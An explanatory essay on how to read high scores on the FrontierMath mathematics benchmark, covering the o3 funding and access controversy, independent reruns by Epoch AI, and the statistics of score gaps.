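# Reading a High Score on a Hard Mathematics Benchmark: Real Gains, Targeted Preparation and General Reasoning

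## What a hard mathematics test measures and what people infer from it

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI models. The practice took hold in the late 1980s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded people who promised working translation and object recognition within a few years, and it needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. It chose shared, narrowly defined problems and scored the resulting systems on data their builders had not seen. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how this method grew from a funder's tool into the main way machine learning researchers judge new ideas.

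Scores also serve as public evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the model of that name in September 2026, presents a mathematics score among its first pieces of evidence for "a new generation of intelligence". The model scored 97.6% on the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, compared with 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Reaching that conclusion from the score takes several inferences, and a lead can be real without supporting the last of them.

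*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together stand in for a "phenomenon", the ability somebody wants to know about. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the task is to give short answers to the problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe the phenomenon directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to. The AIME, an American contest for school students, forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A perfect AIME score would therefore be poor evidence that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers, even if it is good evidence of other things. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only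 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

### Why mathematics

Mathematics suits this kind of testing because a program can check an answer instantly, without a human judge. *AI in math*, by Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath, gives this reason and adds that the hardest problems extend to the edge of human knowledge. Writers can also keep inventing problems, which matters because models improve until the old ones are too easy. By late 2024, the best models scored above 90% on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set. A long problem also requires a chain of exact steps, each depending on the one before, which is close to what many people mean by reasoning.

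Automatic checking works on answers, though, and mathematicians mostly produce arguments. A computer can check a proof only if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Otherwise an expert has to read it. A test that is graded automatically therefore favours problems that end in a number, and those may draw on a different mix of skills. In the LessWrong essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist who has helped select problems for number-answer contests reports that it was surprisingly hard to make such problems creative. The essay argues that the main idea in an AIME problem is almost always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the difficulty lies in calculating correctly under time pressure. The author could see no reason in principle why a number-answer problem should need less creativity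 than a proof, so the criticism is about how such problems tend to turn out in practice.

### FrontierMath

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark developed with funding from OpenAI, on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had worked on it, including professors, writers of olympiad questions and Fields medallists. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer a script could check, such as an integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression. The designers also wanted the problems to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who had not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer, so many of the answers are very large numbers. Epoch AI tested six leading models at the launch, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, one of the Fields medallists who looked at the harder samples,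 expected that in the near term, solving them without a specialist would take something like a graduate student in a related field, working with an AI and a good deal of algebra software.

The problems come in four tiers. Epoch AI describes Tiers 1–3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student. Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that might take an expert weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Some of them came from a two-day meeting in Berkeley in May 2025, announced in Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*. The organisers expected each participant to bring a problem that depended on a technique from their own research. Participants then worked with colleagues in neighbouring fields to make the problems harder for the models of the day, and a panel of judges assessed the results.

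Since corrections in June 2026, the benchmark has had 338 problems, 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Twelve are public, including two from Tier 4. Epoch AI normally reports scores on the rest, so a Tier 4 score is usually out of 41 problems. A score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers, and 87.8% matches 36. The problems that aren't public are called private, but OpenAI has access to some of them.

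In Epoch AI's standard procedure, the model receives a problem, the type of answer to return and a Python tool that can run calculations of up to 30 seconds each. It can use up to one million tokens (chunks of text about the size of a short word) to reason and experiment. It answers by submitting a small Python function that returns the answer, and must do so once it has used 660,000 tokens. It earns one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. The model is told to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the explanation does not affect the score.

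The easiest sample problem in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* is to count the solutions of x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 in a particular finite field. A finite field is a system with a limited number of elements in which one can still add, multiply and divide, and this one has 5¹⁸ elements, nearly four trillion. Solutions that differ only by a common factor count as one, and the solution where all three unknowns are zero does not count.

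Trying every combination is hopeless, so the solver starts small. A few lines of Python give the number of solutions over the fields with 5, 25 and 125 elements: 6, 26 and 126. The tempting guess is that the count is always one more than the size of the field, and the guess is wrong. By a theorem from algebraic geometry (part of what mathematicians still call the Weil conjectures), the count over a field with 5ⁿ elements is

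5ⁿ + 1 − (α₁ⁿ + α₂ⁿ + … + α₆ⁿ),

where the six α are fixed complex numbers, each of absolute value √5. The three small counts are enough to pin down all six. Their powers happen to cancel when n is 1, 2 or 3. When n is 18 they add up to −6 × 5⁹, so the answer is 5¹⁸ + 6 × 5⁹ + 1, or 3,814,708,984,376.

A solver has to know the theorem, see that it applies and run some code. The grading program then compares the solver's thirteen-digit answer with the correct one. Because the curve is the famous Klein quartic, a model that recalled its six constants from the literature could skip most of the work and still get the point.

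### From a score to general reasoning

When FrontierMath appeared, PC Gamer's *A new math benchmark just dropped and leading AI models can solve* called mathematical ability "a general marker of reasoning capabilities". Besiroglu and colleagues were more careful, but they too presented mathematics as a way to assess complex scientific reasoning. General reasoning here means the ability to work out answers to unfamiliar problems across many subjects, including ones that look nothing like the test.

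Freiesleben and Zezulka write the logic of any such step as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports the inference I only when combined with some assumptions A. They borrow a comparison from Kane, a theorist of educational testing, who likened the steps to the spans of a bridge. If one step fails, the whole inference can fail, even if the others hold. Four steps lie between a mathematics score and a conclusion about general reasoning.

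1. The testers obtained the score in the way they describe.
2. The items, meaning the individual problems, were new to the model.
3. The model solved them by reasoning and not by a shortcut.
4. Success on these items predicts success elsewhere.

Test conditions can change a score substantially even when the model stays the same. An important condition is the scaffold (or harness), the software around a model during a test, which covers its prompt, tools, number of attempts and any checking steps. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reported an example from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Both scores are genuine, but the gap between either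 one and a rival model's score from a different set-up means very little.

Practical details of how the test is run also affect scores. According to the notes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organisation raised its token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching the old one. The notes also record that xAI's Grok 4 hit connection errors on 8 of 48 problems in a July 2025 run on Tier 4. Problems interrupted by such errors generally counted as wrong answers.

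Whether a test's problems are new to a model depends on contamination, the presence of those problems, their answers or close copies in its training data. GSM8K is the usual example. When researchers wrote fresh questions of the same kind, models did markedly worse on them, which Bean and colleagues read as a likely sign that the originals had leaked into training. This can happen without cheating, since published problems spread across the web and developers train on much of it. Careful developers check for the overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for instance, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test problems, searching for copied passages, near-duplicates and paraphrases.

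Keeping problems private prevents accidental contamination, but it doesn't constrain a developer who has legitimate access to them. It also doesn't prevent a slower process. Bean and colleagues point out that when a whole field works to raise its score on one benchmark, it ends up keeping the methods that suit that benchmark. The effect resembles contamination even if no problems leak.

Whether a model took a shortcut is the hardest question to settle from a score, because answer-only grading does not check how the model reached the answer. Some shortcuts are guesses, but others are more defensible. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. On a preliminary look, the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Whether this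 should count against the model is arguable. Epoch AI's rules permit looking up papers, and a mathematician who found that preprint would feel entitled to the credit. But the point then reflects skill at finding and using literature, and the author had built the problem to test something else.

The best-studied precedent for whether benchmark results carry over elsewhere is ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into categories. In 2019 a team led by Recht rebuilt it from scratch with new images. Models scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new version but kept their order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better far more securely than claims about how good any of them is. That is mildly encouraging for reading something into a lead, but it is evidence only about moving from one set of photographs to another. Algebraic geometry is much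 further from contract law or software. A model could pass every other check on the list, with fair conditions, unseen problems and honest reasoning, and still be no better than its rivals at anything except mathematics.

### Three explanations of a large lead

Suppose one model scores far above the others. It may have become better at solving unfamiliar problems in general, in mathematics and elsewhere. If so, it should also lead on newly written problems, on proofs as well as numerical answers, and to some extent in other subjects.

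A model may also score high because its developer prepared it for the test. Targeted preparation covers any training, tuning or selection aimed at one test or its style of problem, whether or not the developer has seen the actual items. A company that trained a model on thousands of freshly written number-answer problems in advanced algebra would be doing nothing improper, and the model would really be better at such problems. Its lead would hold up on new problems in the same style but shrink as the format or subject became less similar. If the company had trained the model on the test items themselves, the lead would shrink on new problems of any style.

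The lead may also be an artefact of the test or its conditions, such as a larger token budget, extra attempts, a faulty answer key, or connection failures during the rival model's run. If so, it should shrink or disappear when someone runs both models on the same corrected problems under the same settings.

An artefact casts doubt on whether the gap in scores is real. Targeted preparation gives little reason to doubt that, but it does cast doubt on whether the gap shows general reasoning. These are separate questions, and people who argue about benchmark results often consider only one of them.

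These explanations can all be true at once. A laboratory might build a more capable model, train it heavily on mathematics because automatic checking makes the subject as convenient for training as for testing, and then publish its best result across several settings. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra reports the maximum score at any level of effort. The contributions also interact. Extra computing time helps a model a great deal if it can recognise a promising approach but little if it cannot, so there may be no correct way to divide a ten-point lead between ability and computing budget.

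## The o3 result of December 2024 and its later check

OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 on 20 December 2024, six weeks after FrontierMath appeared. The launch chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, showed o3 scoring 25.2% on FrontierMath and the best earlier model scoring 2.0%. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, said on the livestream that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", a remark BusinessGhana quoted the following April. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering a problem.

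Epoch AI tested the earlier models shown in the chart, while OpenAI tested o3 in-house and gave few details of how. Months later Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, still did not know what the higher figure meant. In a comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer wrote that extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and majority voting (taking the most common answer from many attempts) may have contributed. Glazer also noted that OpenAI's announcement gave two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. o3's lead over the earlier models was at most five to one on the lower score and more than twelve to one on the higher, headline score.

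The headline score also left unclear which problems o3 had solved. About a quarter of the benchmark at the time consisted of olympiad-level Tier 1 problems, so o3 could in theory have scored 25% without solving anything harder, as the LessWrong post *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* pointed out. Figures from Glazer, quoted in the comments on that post, make this unlikely. Of the problems Epoch AI had seen models solve, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. Those figures may include models other than o3. If they held for o3 alone, it would have solved roughly 40% of Tier 1, 25% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3, the tier on which the most quoted remarks about FrontierMath's difficulty were based.

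### Who paid for the benchmark and who could see it

On the day of the launch, Epoch AI posted a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper with a new footnote thanking OpenAI for its support, but few people noticed. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on LessWrong, a discussion forum, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and according to The Decoder's account of the complaint, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

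Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). The safeguard was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on them.

Epoch AI published the full terms a few days later in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems that formed the core of the benchmark. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI had also commissioned a harder set, which later became Tier 4.

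In the same statement, Epoch AI clarified that its contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and conceded that it should have done so more systematically. It did need permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch and received only shortly before the o3 announcement.

One of several objections in the argument that followed was about consent, since some of the mathematicians might have refused to help an AI company improve its models. But not every contributor felt deceived. In the discussion under *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one wrote that it had been easy to infer from the start that the project had an industry sponsor, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. This mathematician had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it, and in hindsight was glad to have stayed.

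Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, was more concerned with the score. He told Fortune that OpenAI had presented o3 in a "manipulative and disgraceful" way, and wanted the company to disclose whether it had trained on the materials directly or indirectly, including by generating new training data from them. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3, but the company had not replied when the article appeared on 21 January.

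The unequal access could have raised o3's score, because OpenAI was able to run FrontierMath whenever it liked and study the solutions, while its competitors could do neither. The secrecy was a serious failing towards the contributors, but it could not by itself raise the score.

### The held-out test

With a held-out problem, the tester keeps the solution, and sometimes the problem itself, from the developer. Epoch AI staff gave three different descriptions of their held-out set within about a week. Besiroglu wrote as if a set unseen by OpenAI already existed. Glazer wrote on Reddit that Epoch AI was still developing one, and that it would allow a test of o3 "without them having any prior exposure to these problems". Epoch AI then described, in a formal statement, a set of 50 problems that was not yet final. OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions.

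The economist Paul Romer discussed the change in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He called the held-out set an illusion and argued that withholding the solutions achieved nothing. The problems had to be solvable, he reasoned, so if Epoch AI could find mathematicians to solve them, OpenAI could hire others to do the same or pay the original writers for their answers.

That goes too far, because keeping the solutions back does guard against accidents, such as a file of answers getting into a training set. To get the solutions anyway, OpenAI would have had to pay experts to solve dozens of research-level problems, and those experts would have known about it. But Romer is right that this was a much weaker test than the one Glazer had promised. A company that has the problem statements knows which topics and techniques will come up, and can prepare for them without knowing the answers.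 It can also run a strong model on each problem many times and treat the most common answer as probably correct.

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a held-out score for either the version of o3 that OpenAI showed in December 2024 or the one it later released. In early 2025, a FrontierMath contributor noted in the comments under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that there were no public held-out results. The contributor had at first mistaken another problem set for the held-out one because Epoch AI's label for that other set included the word "private", which meant only that the set was not public.

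Epoch AI published held-out results for later models, including GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. By the time of GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI had neither statements nor solutions for 20 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI could use those 20 for the kind of test Glazer had described, but it completed Tier 4 only after o3's release.

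### Epoch AI's own runs

The first independent check was of o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 and reported that, at high reasoning effort and prompted to use a Python tool, it solved over 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt, and more than 28% of Tier 3. OpenAI called these numbers provisional, and the accompanying chart showed different runs, made without tools. Epoch AI tested o3-mini at high effort in its own set-up and got 11%.

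OpenAI released o3 in April, and on 18 April Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for the model. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that o4-mini, a newer small model, came first in that round of tests with between 15% and 19%, followed by o3-mini, o3 and the older o1. Models from xAI and Anthropic ranked below all four.

| Model | Tester | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 version | OpenAI | 25.2% | "Aggressive" test-time compute, probably 180 problems |
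| o3, released version | Epoch AI | about 10% | Epoch AI's standard set-up, 290 problems |
| o3-mini, high effort | OpenAI | over 32% | Python tool, first attempt, probably 180 problems |
| o3-mini, high effort | Epoch AI | 11% | Epoch AI's standard set-up, 290 problems |

OpenAI's score is about two and a half times Epoch AI's for o3 and about three times for o3-mini. The models' order hardly changes, since o3-mini matches or beats o3 in both sets of results. OpenAI's numbers were therefore a poor guide to the score a released model would get when others tested it, but a better guide to which of its own models did well on this test.

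The difference misled people who knew the benchmark well. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that Glazer was shocked by the 25% score and expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay's author later tried o3-mini in the ordinary chat interface, mostly on problems from a Hungarian high-school competition. It solved some of them but did somewhat worse than the author had in ninth grade, and the author knew of no recent olympiad problem that it could solve. Glazer replied that the public almost certainly had no way to get the higher level of performance from the model.

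### What could explain the gap

Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's runs of o3 or o3-mini. It suggested that OpenAI might have used more test-time compute, a more powerful scaffold or a different set of problems (the 180 in the November 2024 version instead of the 290 in the February 2025 version). Others added that the released o3 was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions.

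The change in problems alone could hardly make the same model score about 25% on the old set and 10% on the new one. A score of 25.2% on the 180 old problems means about 45 correct answers. If the new set contained all of those problems and o3 solved none of the 110 added ones, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Epoch AI had removed ten problems to publish them, but even if o3 had solved all ten, 35 correct answers would remain, or 12%.

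For o3-mini the mismatch is larger. More than 32% of 180 problems is at least 58, so under the same pessimistic assumptions it would score almost 17% on the new set, compared with the 11% Epoch AI measured. This calculation assumes that Epoch AI carried the old problems over largely unchanged. The added problems could still have been harder and lowered both models' scores by a few points. Epoch AI could have settled the question by counting the correct answers from its own runs on the old 180 problems alone.

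According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the model it had demonstrated in December 2024. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and products, and users could get less test-time compute than the December version had used. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI also said on a livestream that the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use, and that benchmark "disparities" might result.

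If the change of model mattered, o3's scores should also have dropped on tests unrelated to FrontierMath. They did drop on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. The December model scored 76% at its lower compute setting and 88% at its higher one, while the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the released model returned too few answers for a valid score. Compute, model and preparation all changed together, so the drop does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the December model's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, and that it had not trained the released model directly on the test.

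A change of model explains the o3-mini result less well. OpenAI published its 32% on the day it released o3-mini and gave no sign in the announcement that the score came from another version. It may have tested an internal variant without saying so. If it didn't, most of the difference must come from how the two organisations ran the model.

If **more test-time compute** explains the high scores, the high-scoring runs should contain much more reasoning, and the extra reasoning should help solve the problems. Glazer, who had the reasoning traces (the text the model produced while working) from OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run, described them as "extremely long" in the comments under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The model carried on a kind of dialogue with itself, caught many of its own mistakes and backtracked until it reached a solution it was confident in. This surprised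 the essayist, whose own experiments had suggested that o3-mini mostly repeated itself without making progress when given more time, and who then added a note to the essay.

Experiments with a later model suggest that it matters how extra compute is used. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), raising GPT-5's token limit tenfold increased its score only from 25% to 29%, partly because it had rarely reached the old limit. Over 32 runs, it solved 46% of the problems at least once. Repeated attempts could therefore produce a jump like o3's more readily than a higher token limit, provided the system can tell which of its answers is right.

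**A stronger scaffold** could explain why OpenAI's scores were higher than Epoch AI's. If so, Epoch AI would have come close to OpenAI's scores by running the released models in OpenAI's software, but nobody outside OpenAI could try this. Access to Python alone cannot account for the difference between 11% and 32%, because Epoch AI's set-up also let models run Python. OpenAI's scaffold would have had to use Python better, or combine it with longer reasoning or some way of checking answers.

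The scores by tier are harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that o3-mini, at medium effort, did far better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. In OpenAI's runs at high effort, the model did almost as well on Tier 3 as on the whole benchmark. Long reasoning and careful checking might produce that pattern, since they help most on problems that take many steps. Prior knowledge of the answers might also produce it, because a memorised answer is as easy to repeat for a hard problem as for an easy one.

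### Whether OpenAI trained on the problems

In the Reddit post that Romer quotes, Glazer gave a personal opinion that the score was legitimate, reasoning that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. Glazer added that Epoch AI could not vouch for the figure until it had finished its own evaluation. Romer replied that a scientist caught lying loses a career, but a technology company racing to dominate a market may need a false impression to last only a few months. This is a reason to want an independent check, but not evidence that OpenAI cheated.

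OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese responded a few days after the Fortune article, writing that the company had not trained on FrontierMath or on data aimed at it. He said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after fixing o3's training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. This is believable because the set of problems OpenAI probably used is dated 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before the launch. But OpenAI may have had earlier batches, and only OpenAI could check the rest of the account.

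The reruns offer some independent evidence against memorisation. A model that had memorised the answers should be able to produce them in anyone's scaffold, without long reasoning. OpenAI eventually had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Epoch AI's set, or 82%. If o3-mini had learned even half of those, it would have scored about 40% in Epoch AI's test, but it scored 11%. The evidence is weaker for the December version of o3, because no outsider ran that model on FrontierMath, but OpenAI's own lower score for it, 10% at most, also suggests that it had not memorised the answers.

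Large-scale memorisation therefore looks unlikely, and some critics had doubted it too. In *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, the LessWrong contributor guessed that OpenAI would not have wanted to waste such a valuable dataset by training on it. The contributor was worried about validation, which means using problems to find out which methods work. A company might train a second model to judge each step of the first model's reasoning. To check whether those judgments are reliable on hard mathematics, the company needs hard problems with trustworthy worked solutions, and FrontierMath had hundreds. Using them this way could raise the score without any answers entering the training data.

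A commenter under the post doubted that the advantage was large, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians and built a similar set with a modest delay. That may be true, but methods chosen using a substitute would not fit FrontierMath's format and problems as closely. The reruns can't rule out that OpenAI tuned its scaffold on FrontierMath, because such a scaffold would produce high scores inside OpenAI and much lower ones in Epoch AI's set-up, which is what happened. McAleese also denied this kind of use, writing that FrontierMath data had not guided the development of o1 or o3 at all.

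OpenAI's access gave it the opportunity to prepare for the test, but there is no public evidence that it did so. The undisclosed test conditions are a simpler explanation for the discrepancy. The long reasoning traces, the confirmed change of model and the lower score in OpenAI's own announcement suggest that the 25% score came from an expensive system run under favourable settings, and that a figure near 10% was fairer for comparison with other models.

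OpenAI was ahead even on that figure, with its models taking the top four places in Epoch AI's April ranking, which was based on tests Epoch AI ran itself. But OpenAI had the solutions to most of those problems while its competitors had none, so it is unclear from the ranking whether that access contributed to its lead.

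## How chance, difficulty and computing effort shape a gap

A score on a few dozen problems is an estimate, and repeating the test would give a slightly different one. Chance affects the score in two ways, which Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem in one run and miss it in the next. Data noise comes from the choice of problems. The mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 could have written fifty other problems of the same kind, and some of those would have suited one model better than another.

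GPT-5 Pro's results give an idea of the role of chance. Epoch AI tested it twice on the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and it solved six each time. The two runs together solved eight different problems, so only four were solved both times. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored one problem lower than GPT-5 Pro, and Epoch AI rightly said the difference was not statistically significant.

### The standard error of a score

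The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if luck had fallen differently. When each answer is simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of problems. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many problems. The formula assumes that the problems are a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool, and the score is an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. About 95% of the time, the true figure lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one.

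In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems, or 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The previous record was Gemini 3 Pro's 19%, which is 9 of 48. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* described the improvement as "a major leap". The standard errors are:

- GPT-5.2 Pro: √(0.3125 × 0.6875 / 48) = 6.7 points
- Gemini 3 Pro: √(0.1875 × 0.8125 / 48) = 5.6 points
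- the gap between them: √(6.7² + 5.6²) = 8.7 points

The 12.5-point gap is only 1.4 times its standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they rule out chance. The models may still differ in ability, but the test was too small to show which is better, since the 95% range runs from a five-point lead for Gemini to a 30-point lead for GPT-5.2 Pro.

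The gap on the o3 launch chart, by contrast, is too large to be luck. If both scores came from the same 180 problems, o3's 25.2% has a standard error of 3.2 points and the older models' 2.0% has one of 1.0. The gap of 23.2 points is then almost seven times its standard error, and equally good models would produce it less than once in a hundred million tries. Even OpenAI's lower score for o3, if it was close to 10%, is about three standard errors above the older models' score. The lead must therefore come from the model, its preparation or the conditions of the test.

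The formula accounts only for chance. On the old version of Tier 4, Epoch AI marked three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 problems wrong because of repeated connection errors, according to its notes. If the model had solved all three, the gap would have been three problems instead of six. GPT-5.2 Pro also had connection trouble, but Epoch AI typed the problems into the ChatGPT website by hand.

When problems are related, the simple standard error somewhat understates the uncertainty in a score. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the simple one, because a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. FrontierMath has nothing as extreme, but at least one mathematician contributed two Tier 4 problems from the same speciality, and a model that is good at that speciality will probably solve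 both.

### Comparing models problem by problem

Both models attempted the same 48 problems, but the calculation above treats their scores as if they came from different sets of problems. A more precise comparison uses only the problems that one model solved and the other missed, because the rest do not help to decide which model is better.

Epoch AI has not said exactly where GPT-5.2 Pro's and Gemini 3 Pro's results differed, but its announcement limits the possibilities. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, models had together solved 13 of the problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those, plus four new ones. The nine that Gemini 3 Pro solved must all be among the 13, so GPT-5.2 Pro missed at most two of them. If the models were equally good, each problem that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. The sign test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven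 under that assumption.

| Only Gemini 3 Pro solved | Only GPT-5.2 Pro solved | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3% |
| 1 | 7 | 7% |
| 2 | 8 | 11% |

GPT-5.2 Pro's lead looks stronger here than it did at 15%, and in the most favourable case it passes the usual threshold. But one more run could still establish or erase that lead.

Pairing helps because models tend to solve the same problems. Epoch AI pooled its runs on Tiers 1–3 and sorted the results into six groups, mostly by model. Of the 165 problems that any group solved, 140 were solved by at least two. Wang measured the benefit of pairing on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For scores around 50%, a model needs a lead of 11 points for statistical significance without pairing and 8 points with it. Also averaging over repeated runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

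Wang also compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the standard error of a paired gap is usually about the same as that of a single score. At scores around 25%, a lead on 48 problems therefore has to reach about 12 points to stand out from chance. At scores around 40% on the 290 problems of Tiers 1–3, six points are enough. Readers can apply the rule to a published chart without seeing the individual answers.

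By this standard, many announced leads are marginal. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI ran both models in the same scaffold at maximum effort, so the comparison was about as fair as possible. But the tier has only 41 problems, so the 13-point gap amounts to about five problems and is close to the rule of thumb's threshold, which is again roughly 12 points.

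Leaderboards add to the problem because readers compare many models at once, and some gaps will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for this kind of analysis, re-examined one public comparison of several models. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. Record scores also tend to be too high, because the model that holds a record often had a lucky run, and its next score will tend to be a little lower.

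### How the spread of difficulty changes the size of a gap

Even if a gap survives these checks, its size in points depends on how hard the problems are, and especially on how many are about equally hard.

Item response theory, which grew out of educational testing, describes this with a simple model. It places test-takers and items on one scale, so that a person has an ability and an item has a difficulty. In the version named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, the probability of a correct answer is

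P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

Someone whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the odds, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

One imaginary test, the clustered test, has only items of difficulty 4. Another, the spread test, has items that range evenly in difficulty from −6 to 10. A model that improves one unit at a time would score as follows.

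| Ability | Clustered test | Spread test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 43.8% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 73.1% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 88.1% | 74.9% |

The same rise in ability, from 0 to 3, multiplies the clustered score by fifteen and the spread score by one and a half. Each unit of ability adds about six points on the spread test, but on the clustered test the first unit adds three points and the fourth adds 23. A chart of clustered scores over time would therefore show a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump, even if the models improved at a constant rate.

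The first and fourth rows of the clustered column resemble the o3 launch chart, which showed 2.0% and 25.2%. The three units between those rows might be a large improvement or a small one, so the chart's twelvefold ratio can't tell us how big a step o3 was. Similarly, if a cluster of problems lies between the abilities of two rival models tested on the same day, a modest difference in ability produces a very large difference in scores. One remedy is to add tests with items at other levels of difficulty. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, uses a related statistical model.

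### What the tiers can and cannot tell

Scores by tier offer a check within a single benchmark. Imagine three tiers with difficulties of 1, 4 and 7, and a model that again improves from 0 to 3. Its score rises from 27% to 88% on the easiest tier, from 2% to 27% on the middle one, and from 0.1% to 2% on the hardest. The same improvement adds 61, 25 or 2 points depending on the tier, so the overall score depends mainly on how many problems the designers put in each. The breakdown shows that the model now solves most of the easiest problems but far fewer of the rest, whereas the overall score alone could suggest that it had become somewhat better at everything.

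If o3's 25% had come entirely from Tier 1 problems, its lead over models that could not solve olympiad-level problems would have been real, but it would not have been evidence of an ability to do research mathematics. Glazer's figures make this unlikely to be where the whole score came from.

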